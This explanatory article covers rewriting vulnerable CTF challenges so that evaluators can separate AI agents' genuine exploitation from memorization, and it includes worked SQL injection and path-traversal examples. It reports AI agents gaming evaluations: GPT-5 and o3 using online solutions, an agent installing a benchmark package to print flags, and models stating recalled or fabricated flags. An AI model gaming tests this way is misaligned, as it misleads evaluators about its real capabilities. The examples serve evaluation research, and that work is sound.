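# Semantics-preserving source rewrites of vulnerable web and code challenges

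## What a rewritten challenge keeps and what it changes

A semantics-preserving source rewrite is an edited copy of a program that looks different from the original but behaves the same. Researchers make such copies of the deliberately vulnerable programs they use to test how well AI models find and exploit security weaknesses. Many of these programs have been public for years, along with worked solutions, so both may be in a model's training data. A rewritten copy helps show whether a model succeeded by working from the code or by relying on its memory of the original. In the first case, it should do about as well on the copy, and in the second, it may do worse.

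### Challenges and agents

A capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge is a program or system with a deliberate weakness. Exploiting the weakness reveals a secret string, the flag, and submitting the flag proves the solver succeeded. *NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024) collects 200 challenges from New York University's annual contest for testing language models. The categories are cryptography, forensics, exploitation of compiled programs, reverse engineering, web and miscellaneous. In a web challenge, the target is a small website running in a container, an isolated software environment with an open network port. The solver sends the site crafted requests until a response contains the flag.

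The solver in these tests is an agent, a language model that runs commands and tools in a loop until it submits an answer or exhausts its budget. *Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues, 2026) gave its agents a command shell, a Python interpreter and a tool for submitting flags. A run failed after three wrong flags or 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words). The usual score is the solve rate, the share of attempts in which the agent submits the correct flag. Shao and colleagues scored more generously, crediting a model with a challenge if any of five attempts succeeded.

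A source rewrite tests a model only where the model gets the source or the change shows in the server's responses. In the set-up of Shao and colleagues, the prompt contains the challenge's name, category, point value and description, plus a list of the files that human competitors received. The model cannot read the metadata file that holds the flag, and often cannot see the server's source code either. One of their web challenges provides only a one-line joke about smuggling dinosaurs and a network address, so renaming variables in that server would change nothing for the model.

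### Why a correct flag is ambiguous

After a contest, competitors and organizers often publish write-ups that explain the solution step by step and may include the flag. An agent with internet access can fetch one. In 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its evaluation logs for agents doing this on Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from past competitions. It found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 solved a task using an online solution, and one in which the older o3 did. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) added web search to an existing agent, and its success rate on NYU CTF Bench rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. Their logs contained 71 attempts at cheating, 63 of which copied a flag directly from an outside source. In one run, the agent installed the benchmark's own Python package, which exposed every flag, and printed the answer.

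Cutting the network connection stops this kind of lookup but does not address contamination, the presence of test items or their solutions in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) defines contamination to include paraphrases, translations and solution write-ups that keep a problem's structure. *FictionalQA* (2025) cites earlier experiments which found that relatively small amounts of test material, verbatim or reworded, can inflate a score.

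Contamination of the data can lead to memorization, in which the model reproduces an answer or method stored from training instead of working it out from the given code. In its crudest form, the model recalls the flag. According to the survey *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), the developers of EnIGMA, a CTF agent, found that some models wrote out a whole session in a single response without ever interacting with the target. These models invented the commands and results, and ended with a flag memorized during training.

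In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined the logs of 1,435 attempts by six recent models on 240 challenges and sorted the 1,056 recovered flags by origin. The models obtained 72.9% of the flags by executing an attack and 10.9% through reasoning that human reviewers could verify. The remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support. Most of these unsupported flags were exposed in the environment (151 cases), and only 17 involved recall or an outside lookup. In one case of recall, a DeepSeek model could not download the program it needed to run, called the challenge "well-known" and stated the flag anyway.

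Recalled flags look rare in those figures, but an audit of logs cannot detect a recalled method. If a model has memorized a write-up, sends the exploit from it to the live target and reads the flag in the response, the log shows a genuine attack, and Milner and colleagues would count it as one. Their figure for recall is therefore a lower bound on memorization.

Two other approaches test for recalled methods indirectly, and neither is conclusive. Lee and colleagues ran agents on challenges from live competitions, for which no solutions existed yet, and measured a 6.3% success rate, compared with 14.4% on the reused NYU challenges. However, the live challenges were different and may have been harder. The researchers also told an agent not to use any prior knowledge of the assignment. Its successes fell from 49 to 35 out of 360, which they attributed largely to contamination. But chance could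 explain part of a drop that small, the instruction may also have discouraged the use of legitimate knowledge, and nobody can check whether the model obeyed. Rewriting avoids comparing unrelated challenges because each new version is derived from a particular original.

### A login page with an injection flaw

An example challenge, small enough to rewrite by hand, uses Flask, a Python web library, and SQLite, a database stored in a single file.

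```python
import sqlite3
from flask import Flask, request

app = Flask(__name__)
FLAG = open("flag.txt").read()

@app.route("/login", methods=["POST"])
def login():
    username = request.form["username"]
    password = request.form["password"]
    db = sqlite3.connect("users.db")
    query = ("SELECT username FROM users WHERE username = '" + username
             + "' AND password = '" + password + "'")
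    row = db.execute(query).fetchone()
    if row:
        return "Welcome " + row[0] + ": " + FLAG
    return "Invalid login", 401
```

The database holds one account, `admin`, with a long random password. The agent receives this source file and the address of a running copy, but neither `flag.txt` nor `users.db`. A login request carries two form fields. The program joins them into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases, and returns the flag if the query finds a row. For the username `admin` and the password `tulip`, the query is:

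```sql
SELECT username FROM users WHERE username = 'admin' AND password = 'tulip'
```

No row matches, and the response is "Invalid login". Now the agent keeps the password and enters `' OR 1=1 --` as the username:

```sql
SELECT username FROM users WHERE username = '' OR 1=1 --' AND password = 'tulip'
```

The quotation mark at the start of the input closes the string that the programmer opened, so SQLite parses what follows as part of the command. The condition `1=1` is true for every row, and the two hyphens begin a comment, so SQLite ignores the rest of the line, including the password check. The query returns the `admin` row and the response contains the flag.

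Both tricks appear in *SQL Injection*, a chapter of Berkeley's CS 161 textbook on computer security. The chapter also has a longer input that ends the query with a semicolon and starts another. That input fails on this page because Python's `sqlite3` module executes only one statement per call. The same flaw can therefore require a different string depending on the software around it.

A vulnerability class is a type of weakness, usually named by its entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue. The login page's class is SQL injection, listed in MITRE's *CWE-89*. The full description, reproduced in GCVE's *CWE 89*, covers any product that builds an SQL command from outside input without neutralizing the characters that could change the command. MITRE classifies SQL injection as a "Base" weakness, meaning one that is mostly independent of a particular technology, so a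 challenge can keep its class when it moves to another language or database.

*SQL Injections*, a teaching chapter from the University of Wisconsin, gives three conditions for the flaw: the program builds the command at run time, part of the command comes from user input, and no adequate check stops that input from changing the command's meaning. All three hold here. The standard repair, which the Open Source Security Foundation recommends in *Prevent SQL Injection*, is to pass the values to the database separately from the query text. A rewrite that did this by accident would look harmless but remove the vulnerability.

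### Three relations between the original and the copy

Write P for the original application and P′ for the rewritten one. An input x is a complete request, and P(x) is the response to it. (For an application that stores data between requests, x is a whole sequence of requests to a fresh copy.)

**Strict rewrites.** The requirement is

P′(x) = P(x) for every input x.

Renaming the variable `query` to `stmt` preserves the program's behavior on every input, and so does adding a function that nothing calls. But "every input" includes hostile ones, which makes the condition harder to meet than it looks. Suppose an editor swaps the query's two comparisons so that it tests the password before the username. Ordinary logins give the same results as before, so a test suite made up of them would not detect the change. But the username `admin' --`, which gets past the original page by commenting out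 the password check, now fails because the password comparison comes before the comment. The input `' OR 1=1 --` still works because SQL evaluates AND before OR.

**Renamed interfaces.** If the rewrite also changes the names that a client uses, equality fails for a trivial reason: the old request goes to an address that no longer exists. The condition becomes

P′(m(x)) = n(P(x)) for every input x,

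where m is a fixed one-to-one renaming of requests and n a fixed one-to-one renaming of responses. Say that `/login` becomes `/session`, the field `username` becomes `handle`, and "Invalid login" becomes "Access denied". Then m turns a request to `/login` with the username `admin` into a request to `/session` with the handle `admin`, and n changes the wording of the refusal. A new flag is one more entry in n.

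The equation guarantees that an exploit for the original also works on the rewrite once m has translated it. If P(x) contains the flag for some attack x, then the rewritten program's response to m(x) is n(P(x)), which contains the flag under its new name. An evaluator who keeps a rename map, which lists the new name for each old one, can convert the reference solution (a script known to solve the original) without understanding it.

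The map may have to translate names inside the attack itself. If the database column `username` becomes `handle`, the input `' OR 1=1 --` still works, but `' OR username='admin' --` fails until its column name is changed too. In a vulnerable program, an internal name can be part of the behaviour that an attacker observes. The maps m and n must also be limited to exchanging names, because arbitrary one-to-one maps could relate two programs that have little in common through some contrived pairing of inputs and outputs.

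Strict rewrites and renamed interfaces are both behaviour-preserving rewrites. A strict rewrite is one in which m and n change nothing.

**Class-preserving rewrites** keep only the vulnerability class and the idea of the exploit. The program behaves differently, and no renaming accounts for the difference. The swapped comparisons are a very small example. A larger one would move the string-joining from the login to a search page, where the attacker has to pull the flag out of another table. Substituting new names would not fix the old exploit script in that case, so somebody would have to write a new one. The drawback is that the new challenge may be easier or harder than the original for reasons unrelated to memory.

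The kind of rewrite determines which memories remain useful to an agent. A recalled flag is useless once the evaluator changes the flag. A recalled attack string still works on a strict rewrite, by definition. Such a rewrite can interfere with recall only through surface features that do not affect the weakness, such as variable names, comments and layout. If these differ enough, the model may fail to connect the code with what it has memorized. A renamed interface breaks a memorized script, although an agent that reads the source can quickly fix it. A class-preserving rewrite can defeat the attack string as well. General knowledge, such as the fact that building queries by string concatenation invites injection, remains useful after all these changes, as it should, since a human tester would rely on it too.

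Researchers use "semantics-preserving" loosely. Honarvar and colleagues apply the term to the transformations in their tool Evolve-CTF, which rename identifiers, insert code that has no effect and obfuscate whole files, but leave the exploit strategy unchanged. But their list of further semantics-preserving transformations includes refactoring the vulnerability itself, which can easily change how a program responds to an attack. Two studies that use the term may therefore have held different things constant.

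### Metamorphic testing

The underlying method is older than language models. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) describes a way to test programs whose output is hard to verify. One example is a program that finds the shortest path between two points, x and y, in a network. In a large network, it is impractical to check that no shorter path exists. But if every connection runs both ways, the shortest distance from y to x must equal the shortest distance from x to y. The tester can therefore swap the endpoints and run the program again. If the two distances differ, the program has an error, and the tester can detect it without knowing the correct distance.

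Metamorphic testing changes an input in a way whose effect on the correct output is known, then checks the output. *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (2022) calls the original input the source test case and the changed one the follow-up test case. The property that must hold across them is the metamorphic relation. Chen and colleagues applied the technique to tests that a program had already passed, reasoning that a program can pass a test and still contain a fault. Much the same is true of a solver that has solved a challenge.

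Honarvar and colleagues describe their work as metamorphic testing and, to their knowledge, the first application of it to CTF challenges. The system under test is now the agent. The original challenge is the source test case, the rewritten challenge is the follow-up, and the expected relation is that an agent that can solve one can also solve the other. This relation is weaker than the equations for P and P′, which hold exactly or not at all, because agents vary from run to run and a program can become much harder to read while keeping its behaviour. Unequal distances prove that the path-finding program has a bug, but a lower solve rate on rewritten challenges has several possible causes, including memorization.

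## Renaming identifiers, files, endpoints and challenge titles

Renaming can break a program because one word can name several different things. The login page's source uses `username` twice as a Python variable, once as the form field that the client sends, and twice as a database column. A search-and-replace would change all five and break the page, because the database file would still have a column called `username` and clients would still send a field of that name.

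### From syntax tree to rename map

A renaming tool first parses the code into a syntax tree, a data structure that labels each piece of the program as a variable, a string, a function call and so on. Honarvar and colleagues used LibCST, a Python library whose trees also keep comments and spacing, so the output differs from the original only where the tool changed something. The variable `username` and the string `"username"` are different kinds of node in the tree, so the tool can rename one without changing the other. A Python parser also treats an SQL query as a string, so changing the column names inside it requires a separate SQL parser or manual editing.

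The tool then matches each use of a name to its definition. In Python, a variable assigned inside a function normally belongs to that function, so a `db` in one function is unrelated to a `db` in another. The program defines `FLAG` at the top of the file and reads it inside `login`, so both places need the same new name. Names that belong to a library, such as `form`, `execute` and `fetchone`, must stay the same. The hardest cases are names that the program looks up while it runs. Python's `getattr` fetches an attribute whose name is held in a string, and that string may come from a user's request, so no parser can find every such use in advance.

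A new name must not be a reserved word, such as `class`, or a name already in use where the old one was visible. For example, if the tool renames the variable `username` to `request`, the first line of the function becomes `request = request.form["username"]`. Python then treats `request` as a local variable throughout the function, and the line fails because it reads that variable before giving it a value.

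All replacements should happen in a single pass, because if the map swaps two names, replacing them one after the other would turn both into the same name. In a program with several files, the pass also has to cover every file that imports a renamed function and update every import statement that mentions a renamed file.

The rename map should record what kind of thing each name belongs to, along with the old and new names, because the names alone may be ambiguous. For example, an editor could rename a `username` variable to `who`, a `username` form field to `handle` and a `username` column to `member_name`. A script translating an exploit would then need the kind to choose the right replacement for each `username`.

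### Random strings, placeholders and plausible words

The choice of new names decides how much harder the code becomes to read. *When Names Disappear* (2025) compared four kinds of replacement for testing whether models can predict what a program will do when it runs. They were placeholders that keep the role (`class1`, `var2`), look-alike strings, terms from an unrelated field such as medicine, and names that imply the wrong behaviour, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds numbers. Random strings and ordinary synonyms are two further options. For the login page's variable `query`, the choices might look like this:

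| Kind of name | Example | Effect on a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | `stmt` | The purpose is still clear |
| Neutral placeholder | `var4` | The purpose is gone, but the name does not mislead |
| Random string | `xq7vbl` | The purpose is gone, and the name is hard to remember |
| Look-alike string | `l1I1ll` | Two variables are easy to confuse |
| Unrelated term | `glucagon_d6` | The name suggests the wrong subject |
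| Misleading name | `escaped_query` | The name suggests that the input is safe |

*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which renaming identifiers also significantly lowered people's performance on programming tasks. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) describes an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which shuffled or misleading names hurt code-analysis models more than random strings did. The experiment used models from the CodeBERT family, which are much older and smaller than the models used in current agents, so the result may not carry over.

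For a memorization check, synonyms are the best choice in principle. They change the text but leave the code about as readable as before, so a lower score is less likely to come from the code being harder to understand. However, synonyms change the text less than other renamings do, so a model may still recognize the program. Misleading names test whether a model relies on names more than on the code itself. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) describes its confusing names as a stress test and cautions that the results do not estimate how often models fail on real projects.

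Honarvar and colleagues used two kinds of new names: random strings in various languages, and programming terms taken from a word list and joined. The joined terms look plausible but are unrelated to what the variable does. Agents solved 97.3% of the renamed challenges, compared with 98.0% of the originals. But renaming can remove a real hint. One of their challenges, from InterCode, requires the solver to edit a file so that it calls a function named `print_flag`. After renaming, the solver has to find out which function prints the flag.

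### Names that a web application shares

Variables in a standalone script can be renamed without affecting anything else, but a web application shares many of its names with a browser, a database and the software that starts it. Each of these has its own copy of the names it shares, so a rename has to be made there too.

| Name | Where else it appears |
|---|---|
| Route, such as `/login` | Links, redirects, the form's target, browser scripts, proxy rules, the exploit |
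| Form field | The HTML input, browser scripts, the server's lookup, the exploit |
| Template variable | The server call that fills in the page, and the page template |
| Page element identifier | Browser scripts and style sheets |
| Database table or column | The schema, the starting data, every query, any injected SQL |
| Cookie or session key | The code that sets it, the code that reads it, any exploit that forges it |
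| Configuration key or file name | Environment files, the container's build file, the start command |

Flask fills in a page template with a call such as `render_template("home.html", username=username)`. The first `username` is the name the template uses, and the second is a local variable. A tool can rename the local variable without changing the template, but if it renames the first `username`, it must update the template too.

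A missed copy does not always cause a visible error. If the server looks for `handle` and the browser still sends `username`, `request.form["handle"]` produces an error page, but `request.form.get("handle")` returns an empty value and the server continues as though the user had typed nothing. Similarly, if a cookie name is mismatched, every login appears to succeed, but the next page treats the visitor as logged out.

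Some names have to stay the same because outside software fixes them. Browsers rely on standard header names, and SQLite keeps its list of tables in `sqlite_master`. Other names can change, but only to something a solver could find. Many web challenges hide a page at an address such as `/admin` and leave the solver to guess it. `/manage` is a fair replacement, but a random string would make the page impossible to find unless the application revealed the address elsewhere.

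### The login page under new names

The following version renames the interface, the database and the local variables of the login page, using ordinary words throughout:

```python
import sqlite3
from flask import Flask, request

app = Flask(__name__)
FLAG = open("flag.txt").read()

@app.route("/session", methods=["POST"])
def open_session():
    handle = request.form["handle"]
    passphrase = request.form["passphrase"]
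    store = sqlite3.connect("members.db")
    stmt = ("SELECT handle FROM members WHERE handle = '" + handle
            + "' AND passphrase = '" + passphrase + "'")
    found = store.execute(stmt).fetchone()
    if found:
        return "Signed in as " + found[0] + ": " + FLAG
    return "Access denied", 401
```

`FLAG` and `flag.txt` keep their names because they are common to a great many CTF challenges and identify none in particular. The variable `app` stays too, since Flask's start command looks for it by default. The evaluator also has to rebuild the database with the new table and column names, and put a new flag in `flag.txt`. The rename map reads:

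| Kind | Old | New |
|---|---|---|
| Route | `/login` | `/session` |
| Form field, variable, column | `username` | `handle` |
| Form field, variable, column | `password` | `passphrase` |
| Table | `users` | `members` |
| Database file | `users.db` | `members.db` |
| Function | `login` | `open_session` |
| Variables | `db`, `query`, `row` | `store`, `stmt`, `found` |
| Response text | `Welcome`, `Invalid login` | `Signed in as`, `Access denied` |

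The reference solution for the original is a single request:

```python
requests.post(base + "/login",
              data={"username": "' OR 1=1 --", "password": "x"})
```

Looking up each name in the map gives the solution for the renamed page:

```python
requests.post(base + "/session",
              data={"handle": "' OR 1=1 --", "passphrase": "x"})
```

The attack string contains no names and stays the same. A longer one, which makes the original page print the definition of its own user table, does contain a name to translate:

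```sql
' UNION SELECT sql FROM sqlite_master WHERE name='users' --
```

Only `users` changes in the translation, to `members`. `sql`, `sqlite_master` and `name` stay the same because they belong to SQLite. The response contains the table definition, so the names in it also change.

There are also requests that no rename map can translate. An attacker who cannot see the table definition may guess it one character at a time:

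```sql
' OR (SELECT substr(sql, 14, 1) FROM sqlite_master) = 'u' --
```

This tests whether the fourteenth character of the definition is `u`. On the original page, the definition begins `CREATE TABLE users`, so the test succeeds and the page returns the flag. On the renamed page that character is `m`, so the same request fails. The map replaces only whole names, so it leaves the single letter `u` in the request unchanged. The equation for renamed interfaces therefore holds for requests that use whole names but can fail for requests that test individual characters. In practice this rarely matters to an evaluator, because a script that guesses letters tries them all and would find `m` too.

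### What renaming leaves recognizable

A model can recognize a challenge by things other than its identifiers. After a tool has renamed the variables, functions and classes, these cues may remain:

- String constants, including page headings, the names of sample users and encryption keys written into the code.
- Error messages, both those the programmer wrote and those a database or framework produces.
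- Dependency versions. A file that pins an old release of a library narrows down when somebody wrote the challenge. If the weakness lies in that release, the version cannot change.
- Comments, which LibCST preserves along with any old names inside them.
- Version history. A forgotten `.git` folder contains the original code and every old name.
- The title, description and identifier of the task.
- The flag, if the evaluator does not replace it.

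Agents use such material. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) cites an audit that found agents could inspect Git logs to reconstruct how a benchmark was built. In the web-search experiment by Lee and colleagues, the agent began each challenge with a search, and an unchanged title makes a convenient query. The agent that took a flag from the NYU benchmark's own package looked it up by the challenge's identifier, so renaming every variable in the program would not have stopped it.

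The task description may mention names from the code, so those names must be changed there too. Sajadi, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Consider Security?*, prepared 150 Stack Overflow questions to test whether models warn about insecure code. Their tool replaced variable names in the vulnerable snippet with dummies such as `VAR_0`, and they carried the new names over to the other snippets in the same question. One researcher then checked all 150 questions by hand to make the prose match the code.

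The flag is the easiest cue to remove. The security company XBOW has published 104 web challenges that let users set the flag when they build the container. *Mako* (2026) tested an agent on them with a new random flag for every run.

Searching the source code is not enough to find less obvious cues. In *Discovery or Memorization?*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built the AnonVul benchmark from 132 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in open-source software and tried to hide which product each one came from. They distinguish single cues, such as a product name or version number, from cues that identify the product only in combination, such as a set of routes, headers and network ports. After scanning the files, they ran each application with invented users and inspected its pages, headers, responses and login tokens for cues they had missed. They fixed what they found and repeated both checks.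 They kept roles, permissions and workflows because an agent needs these to reason about security.

### Changing only the title or the description

An evaluator can also leave the program alone and change only how the task presents it. Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Reveree*, did this for reverse engineering, which means working out what a compiled program does without access to its source code. Of their 88 challenges, 27 came from picoCTF, a contest aimed at high-school students, and 61 came from the NYU collection. They tested nine models with an existing agent framework and reported memorization results for three: Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5 and version 5.3 of OpenAI's Codex.

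They began by giving each model only a challenge's description, with no program or tools, and asking for the flag. On picoCTF, Opus 4.7 produced the exact flag for two of the 27 challenges (7.4%), and GPT-5 and Codex produced none. The researchers also counted partial matches, answers that shared at least four consecutive characters with the real flag. By that measure, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5 each reached 25.9%, and Codex reached 18.5%. On the NYU challenges, no model produced an exact flag, and partial matches came to at most 3.3%.

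An exact match is strong evidence of memorization, since nobody derives a long secret string from a short description. Partial matches are harder to interpret. Flags often consist of words about the challenge in altered spelling, so a model might guess four characters from the description. Counting only exact matches can also miss memorization. *HackSynth* (2024) points out that picoCTF flags can differ between users and change over time. A model that had memorized a write-up might therefore recall another competitor's flag, which would count as a partial match at best.

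For the second test, the researchers took the challenges that each model had solved and edited them by hand, giving them a new title in one version and a paraphrased description in the other. The agent then made one attempt at each edited challenge, with everything else unchanged. The binary, meaning the compiled program itself, was the same file as before. The solve rate started at 100% by construction and fell by these amounts, in percentage points:

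| Model | picoCTF, new title | picoCTF, new description | NYU, new title | NYU, new description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | 0 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| Codex | 5 | 5 | 18.8 | 12.5 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 30.0 | 25.0 |

A 5-point drop on picoCTF is about one challenge. The larger percentage drops on the NYU set also represent only a few challenges, because the models had solved fewer of them originally. Codex had solved about 16, so its two drops amount to three and two challenges. Part of each drop may be chance, because a model sometimes fails a challenge it solved before, even when nothing has changed.

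The falls were much larger on the NYU challenges than on picoCTF, even though the models recalled picoCTF flags and almost no NYU flags. This is odd if memorized flags explain the falls. One possible reason is that the picoCTF challenges were easier. The median successful run took 0.6 minutes on picoCTF and 1.9 minutes on the NYU set, and a model that can easily solve a challenge from scratch loses little when it can't rely on memory. The models may also have memorized methods for the NYU challenges without memorizing the flags, which the first test could not detect.

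A third possibility is that the edits removed useful hints. CTF titles are often puns on the solution. For example, the title of the NYU challenge "whataxor" hints at XOR, a basic operation that challenge authors often use to disguise data. A solver who sees that title knows what to look for, even without remembering the contest. Benkraouda and colleagues state that their edits did not change the meaning of the challenges, but a new title can remove a hint without changing the task.

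They also measured how many of eight stages each run completed, from identifying the file type to submitting the flag. With new titles, coverage of these stages fell by 5 to 12 points on picoCTF and by 0 to 11 points on the NYU challenges. These figures do not fit their description of the change as near zero on picoCTF and larger on the NYU set. On picoCTF, the agents still found the flags but completed fewer of the recognized steps along the way, a change that the solve rate alone does not capture.

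These results show that the wording around a challenge matters for some models, so an evaluator who rewrites the code but keeps the title and description leaves that influence in place. They don't measure sensitivity to names inside a program, because the binary never changed.

### Tests with renamed endpoints

No published test appears to measure the effect of renaming endpoints in web CTF challenges. The closest evidence comes from the AnonVul benchmark, which uses real web applications and other server software. Its vulnerabilities are business logic flaws, in which the software fails to enforce its own rules about who may do what.

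One comes from Graylog, a program for managing log files. An ordinary user may create access tokens for their own account. The faulty version checks whether the requester may create a token, but takes the account that will own it from the request. A user who names an administrator's account therefore gets a token with the administrator's powers. In the disguised version, Graylog became "operations-console", the endpoint for creating tokens got a new address ending in `gen-token/{name}`, and 13 other identifying details changed. The rate at which agents found the flaw fell by 40%, but that comparison rests on only about a dozen attempts per version, from six agents and two levels of access to the software.

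On a selected group of 20 vulnerabilities, the agents found the flaw in 21.25% of attempts (51 of 240) when the software was disguised and 40.83% (98 of 240) when Yang and colleagues restored its identity. In 31.3% of the attempts with the identity visible, the agent referred to concrete prior knowledge of the product. For example, while working on the undisguised Graylog, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that it was looking at known Graylog vulnerabilities, and it then found the flaw. Three other models also tried to recall Graylog's history but came up with nothing that helped.

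The gap is much larger than the one Honarvar and colleagues measured after renaming identifiers, but the two are not comparable. An agent that knows it is attacking Graylog can use what it knows about the product's accounts, permissions and interface, and any memory of the particular flaw, some of which is ordinary expertise. The disguise also removed product names, routes, headers and version numbers together, so the figures don't show how much of the difference came from hiding the endpoints.

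## Restructuring code and inserting code that has no effect

Renaming keeps a program's loops and branches in the same order, so a model may still recognize the program. An editor can go further by restructuring the code or inserting code that has no effect. The aim in both cases is a strict rewrite, in which every request, hostile or not, gets the same response as before.

Published tools often fail to meet that standard. Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, collected 94 transformations that 28 publications had used as semantics-preserving. They implemented 39 and checked up to 20 rewritten functions by hand for each. Twenty-three of the 39 changed what the code did. Some of the 94 look doubtful even without testing. For example, five publications add a print statement, which is harmless if the text goes to a server's log but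 changes the behaviour of a program that prints its answer.

### Converting loops

Python's `for` loop advances its counter automatically, while a `while` loop needs a line that does so. This code adds up the digits of a voucher code and skips any hyphens:

```python
# before
for i in range(len(code)):
    if code[i] == "-":
        continue
    total += int(code[i])

# after (faulty)
i = 0
while i < len(code):
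    if code[i] == "-":
        continue
    total += int(code[i])
    i += 1
```

Both versions give 12 for the code `4071`. For `40-71`, the second version never finishes, because `continue` skips `i += 1`. The conversion is safe if every path through the loop body advances the counter exactly once and the body does not otherwise change the counter or the length of `code`. Later code also must not rely on the final value of `i`, which is one higher after the `while` loop.

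*SCRBench* (Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues, 2026) automatically converted loops in short Python programs and rejected any version that failed its tests or exceeded a time limit. That check would catch the endless loop above only if a test contained a hyphen. In a web challenge, the mistake would add a second vulnerability, since anyone could tie up the server by sending a hyphen.

### Reordering statements

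Suppose an application serves files from one folder. It removes `../` from the requested name, because in a file path `../` means the folder above. It then decodes the name, turning codes such as `%2e` into characters, in this case a full stop.

```python
# before
name = name.replace("../", "")
name = unquote(name)

# after (faulty)
name = unquote(name)
name = name.replace("../", "")
```

In the original, the string `%2e%2e/flag.txt` passes the filter and then decodes to `../flag.txt`, which leads out of the folder. After the swap, the filter runs on the decoded name and removes the `../`, so the attack fails. As with the swapped comparisons on the login page, tests that use only ordinary inputs would miss the change.

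Swapping two neighbouring statements preserves behaviour if neither writes a value that the other reads or writes, neither can end the function early, and they do not affect the same file, database or response. The lines above break the first condition because both read and write `name`. The two lines of the login page that fetch the username and password break the second because each ends the request with an error if its field is missing. If both fields are missing, the order of the lines determines which field Flask names in its error message when debug mode is on.

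### Splitting and merging functions

An editor can move part of a function into a new one. On the login page, that could be the database lookup:

```python
# before
query = ("SELECT username FROM users WHERE username = '" + username
         + "' AND password = '" + password + "'")
row = db.execute(query).fetchone()

# after
def find_user(db, username, password):
    query = ("SELECT username FROM users WHERE username = '" + username
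             + "' AND password = '" + password + "'")
    return db.execute(query).fetchone()

row = find_user(db, username, password)
```

The new function must receive every value that the moved lines read and hand back every value that later code needs. This split does both, and the injection works as before. The moved lines must also not contain a `return` that was meant to end the original function. Access checks often do:

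```python
# before
if not session.get("admin"):
    return "Forbidden", 403

# after (faulty)
def check_admin():
    if not session.get("admin"):
        return "Forbidden", 403

check_admin()
```

In the faulty version, `return` exits only `check_admin`, so the rest of the page runs for every visitor. If the flag is on that page, an agent can collect it without exploiting the intended weakness, so the rewritten challenge may be easier than the original.

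Merging is the reverse operation, in which the editor replaces a function call with a copy of the function's body. A `return` in the middle of the copied lines would end the calling function too early, and a copied local variable could overwrite one of the caller's. The merge is safe if the copied function returns only at its end and shares no variable names with its caller.

### Adding branches, functions and comments

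A branch whose condition is always false never runs, so it seems that anything can go inside it. In Python that is not quite true:

```python
# before
def login():
    username = request.form["username"]

# after (faulty)
def login():
    if len("abc") > 5:
        FLAG = "none"
    username = request.form["username"]
```

The rest of `login` stays the same. The assignment to `FLAG` never runs, but it still makes `FLAG` a local variable, so the page fails when it tries to return the flag. Renaming `username` to `request` causes the same problem. A login with a wrong password still returns "Invalid login" without reaching that line, so the fault appears only in successful logins, including the attack. The condition must be false in every state of the program and have no side effects, and the inserted code must not assign to a name that the function reads from outside. The same rules apply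 to a loop that never starts.

Another common insertion wraps existing code in an error handler:

```python
# before
row = db.execute(query).fetchone()

# after (faulty)
try:
    row = db.execute(query).fetchone()
except sqlite3.Error:
    row = None
```

A single quotation mark entered as the username produces a malformed query. The original page responds with a server error, a common first sign of SQL injection. The page wrapped in an error handler responds with "Invalid login", which hides that sign but leaves the vulnerability in place. Adding a handler preserves behaviour only if it never catches an error that the original would have let through.

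Unused functions and comments are safer, since Python does not run a function until something calls it and ignores comments altogether:

```python
# before
def total(prices):
    return sum(prices)

# after
def total(prices):
    # rounds to the nearest penny
    def adjust(x, y=3):
        return x * y
    return sum(prices)
```

The comment is false, but `total` gives the same results. An added function needs a name that does not clash with an existing one, and defining it must have no side effects. In Flask, for example, the line `@app.route("/status")` above a function publishes it as a web page, even if no other code calls it. Adding a comment can also change behavior. A line starting with `#` becomes part of the string if it is inserted inside a multi-line string, and a comment added to an HTML template usually reaches the browser in the response.

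### How Evolve-CTF makes 24 versions of a challenge

Evolve-CTF, which Honarvar and colleagues introduced in February 2026, works on challenges written in Python and has seven transformations:

| Label | What it does |
|---|---|
| R | Renames all variables, functions and classes |
| T1 | Inserts nested loops, the outermost of which never runs |
| T2 | Inserts nested branches whose outer condition is false, or wraps existing code in error handlers |
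| T3 | Inserts nested functions that have no effect on the program |
| T4 | Inserts comments, including misleading English sentences, fragments of other programming languages and random text |
| T5 | Applies T1, T2, T3 and T4 in turn, with fewer insertions of each |
| O | Runs PyObfuscator, an outside tool that renames everything, removes documentation, encrypts strings and compresses the file |

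Each version uses one of the insertions T1 to T5 or none, which gives six options. R and O can each be applied or left out, so there are 6 × 2 × 2 = 24 versions, including the untouched original. Renaming comes first and applies only to the challenge's own names. The obfuscator comes last because the tool can't edit a file after compressing it.

The tool disguises the conditions that keep its loops and branches from running. One inserted loop, slightly simplified, begins:

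```python
while ((ord(",") + ord("P")) * ord("G")) % 2 != sum(range(10)) % 3:
```

`ord` gives a character's numeric code. On the left side, (44 + 80) × 71 is even, so the remainder when divided by 2 is 0. On the right side, the numbers from 0 to 9 add up to 45, and the remainder when divided by 3 is also 0. The two sides are equal, so the loop never starts, but a reader has to do the arithmetic to find out.

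Inserted code may reuse names from the original program, which makes it harder to dismiss as irrelevant. Honarvar and colleagues argue that reusing names is safe inside the inserted loops because those lines can never run. The `FLAG` example above is an exception, since an assignment can change how Python treats a name even if it never runs. Evolve-CTF also checks each version against a known solution, which would expose such an error if the solution ran the affected function.

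With T5, later insertions can land inside earlier ones, so a comment may sit in a loop inside a branch inside an unused function. In one example, 28 lines of inserted code separate the two lines of a short function. T5 makes about as many insertions in total as a single transformation does, so it mainly tests the effect of mixing transformations.

### The experiment

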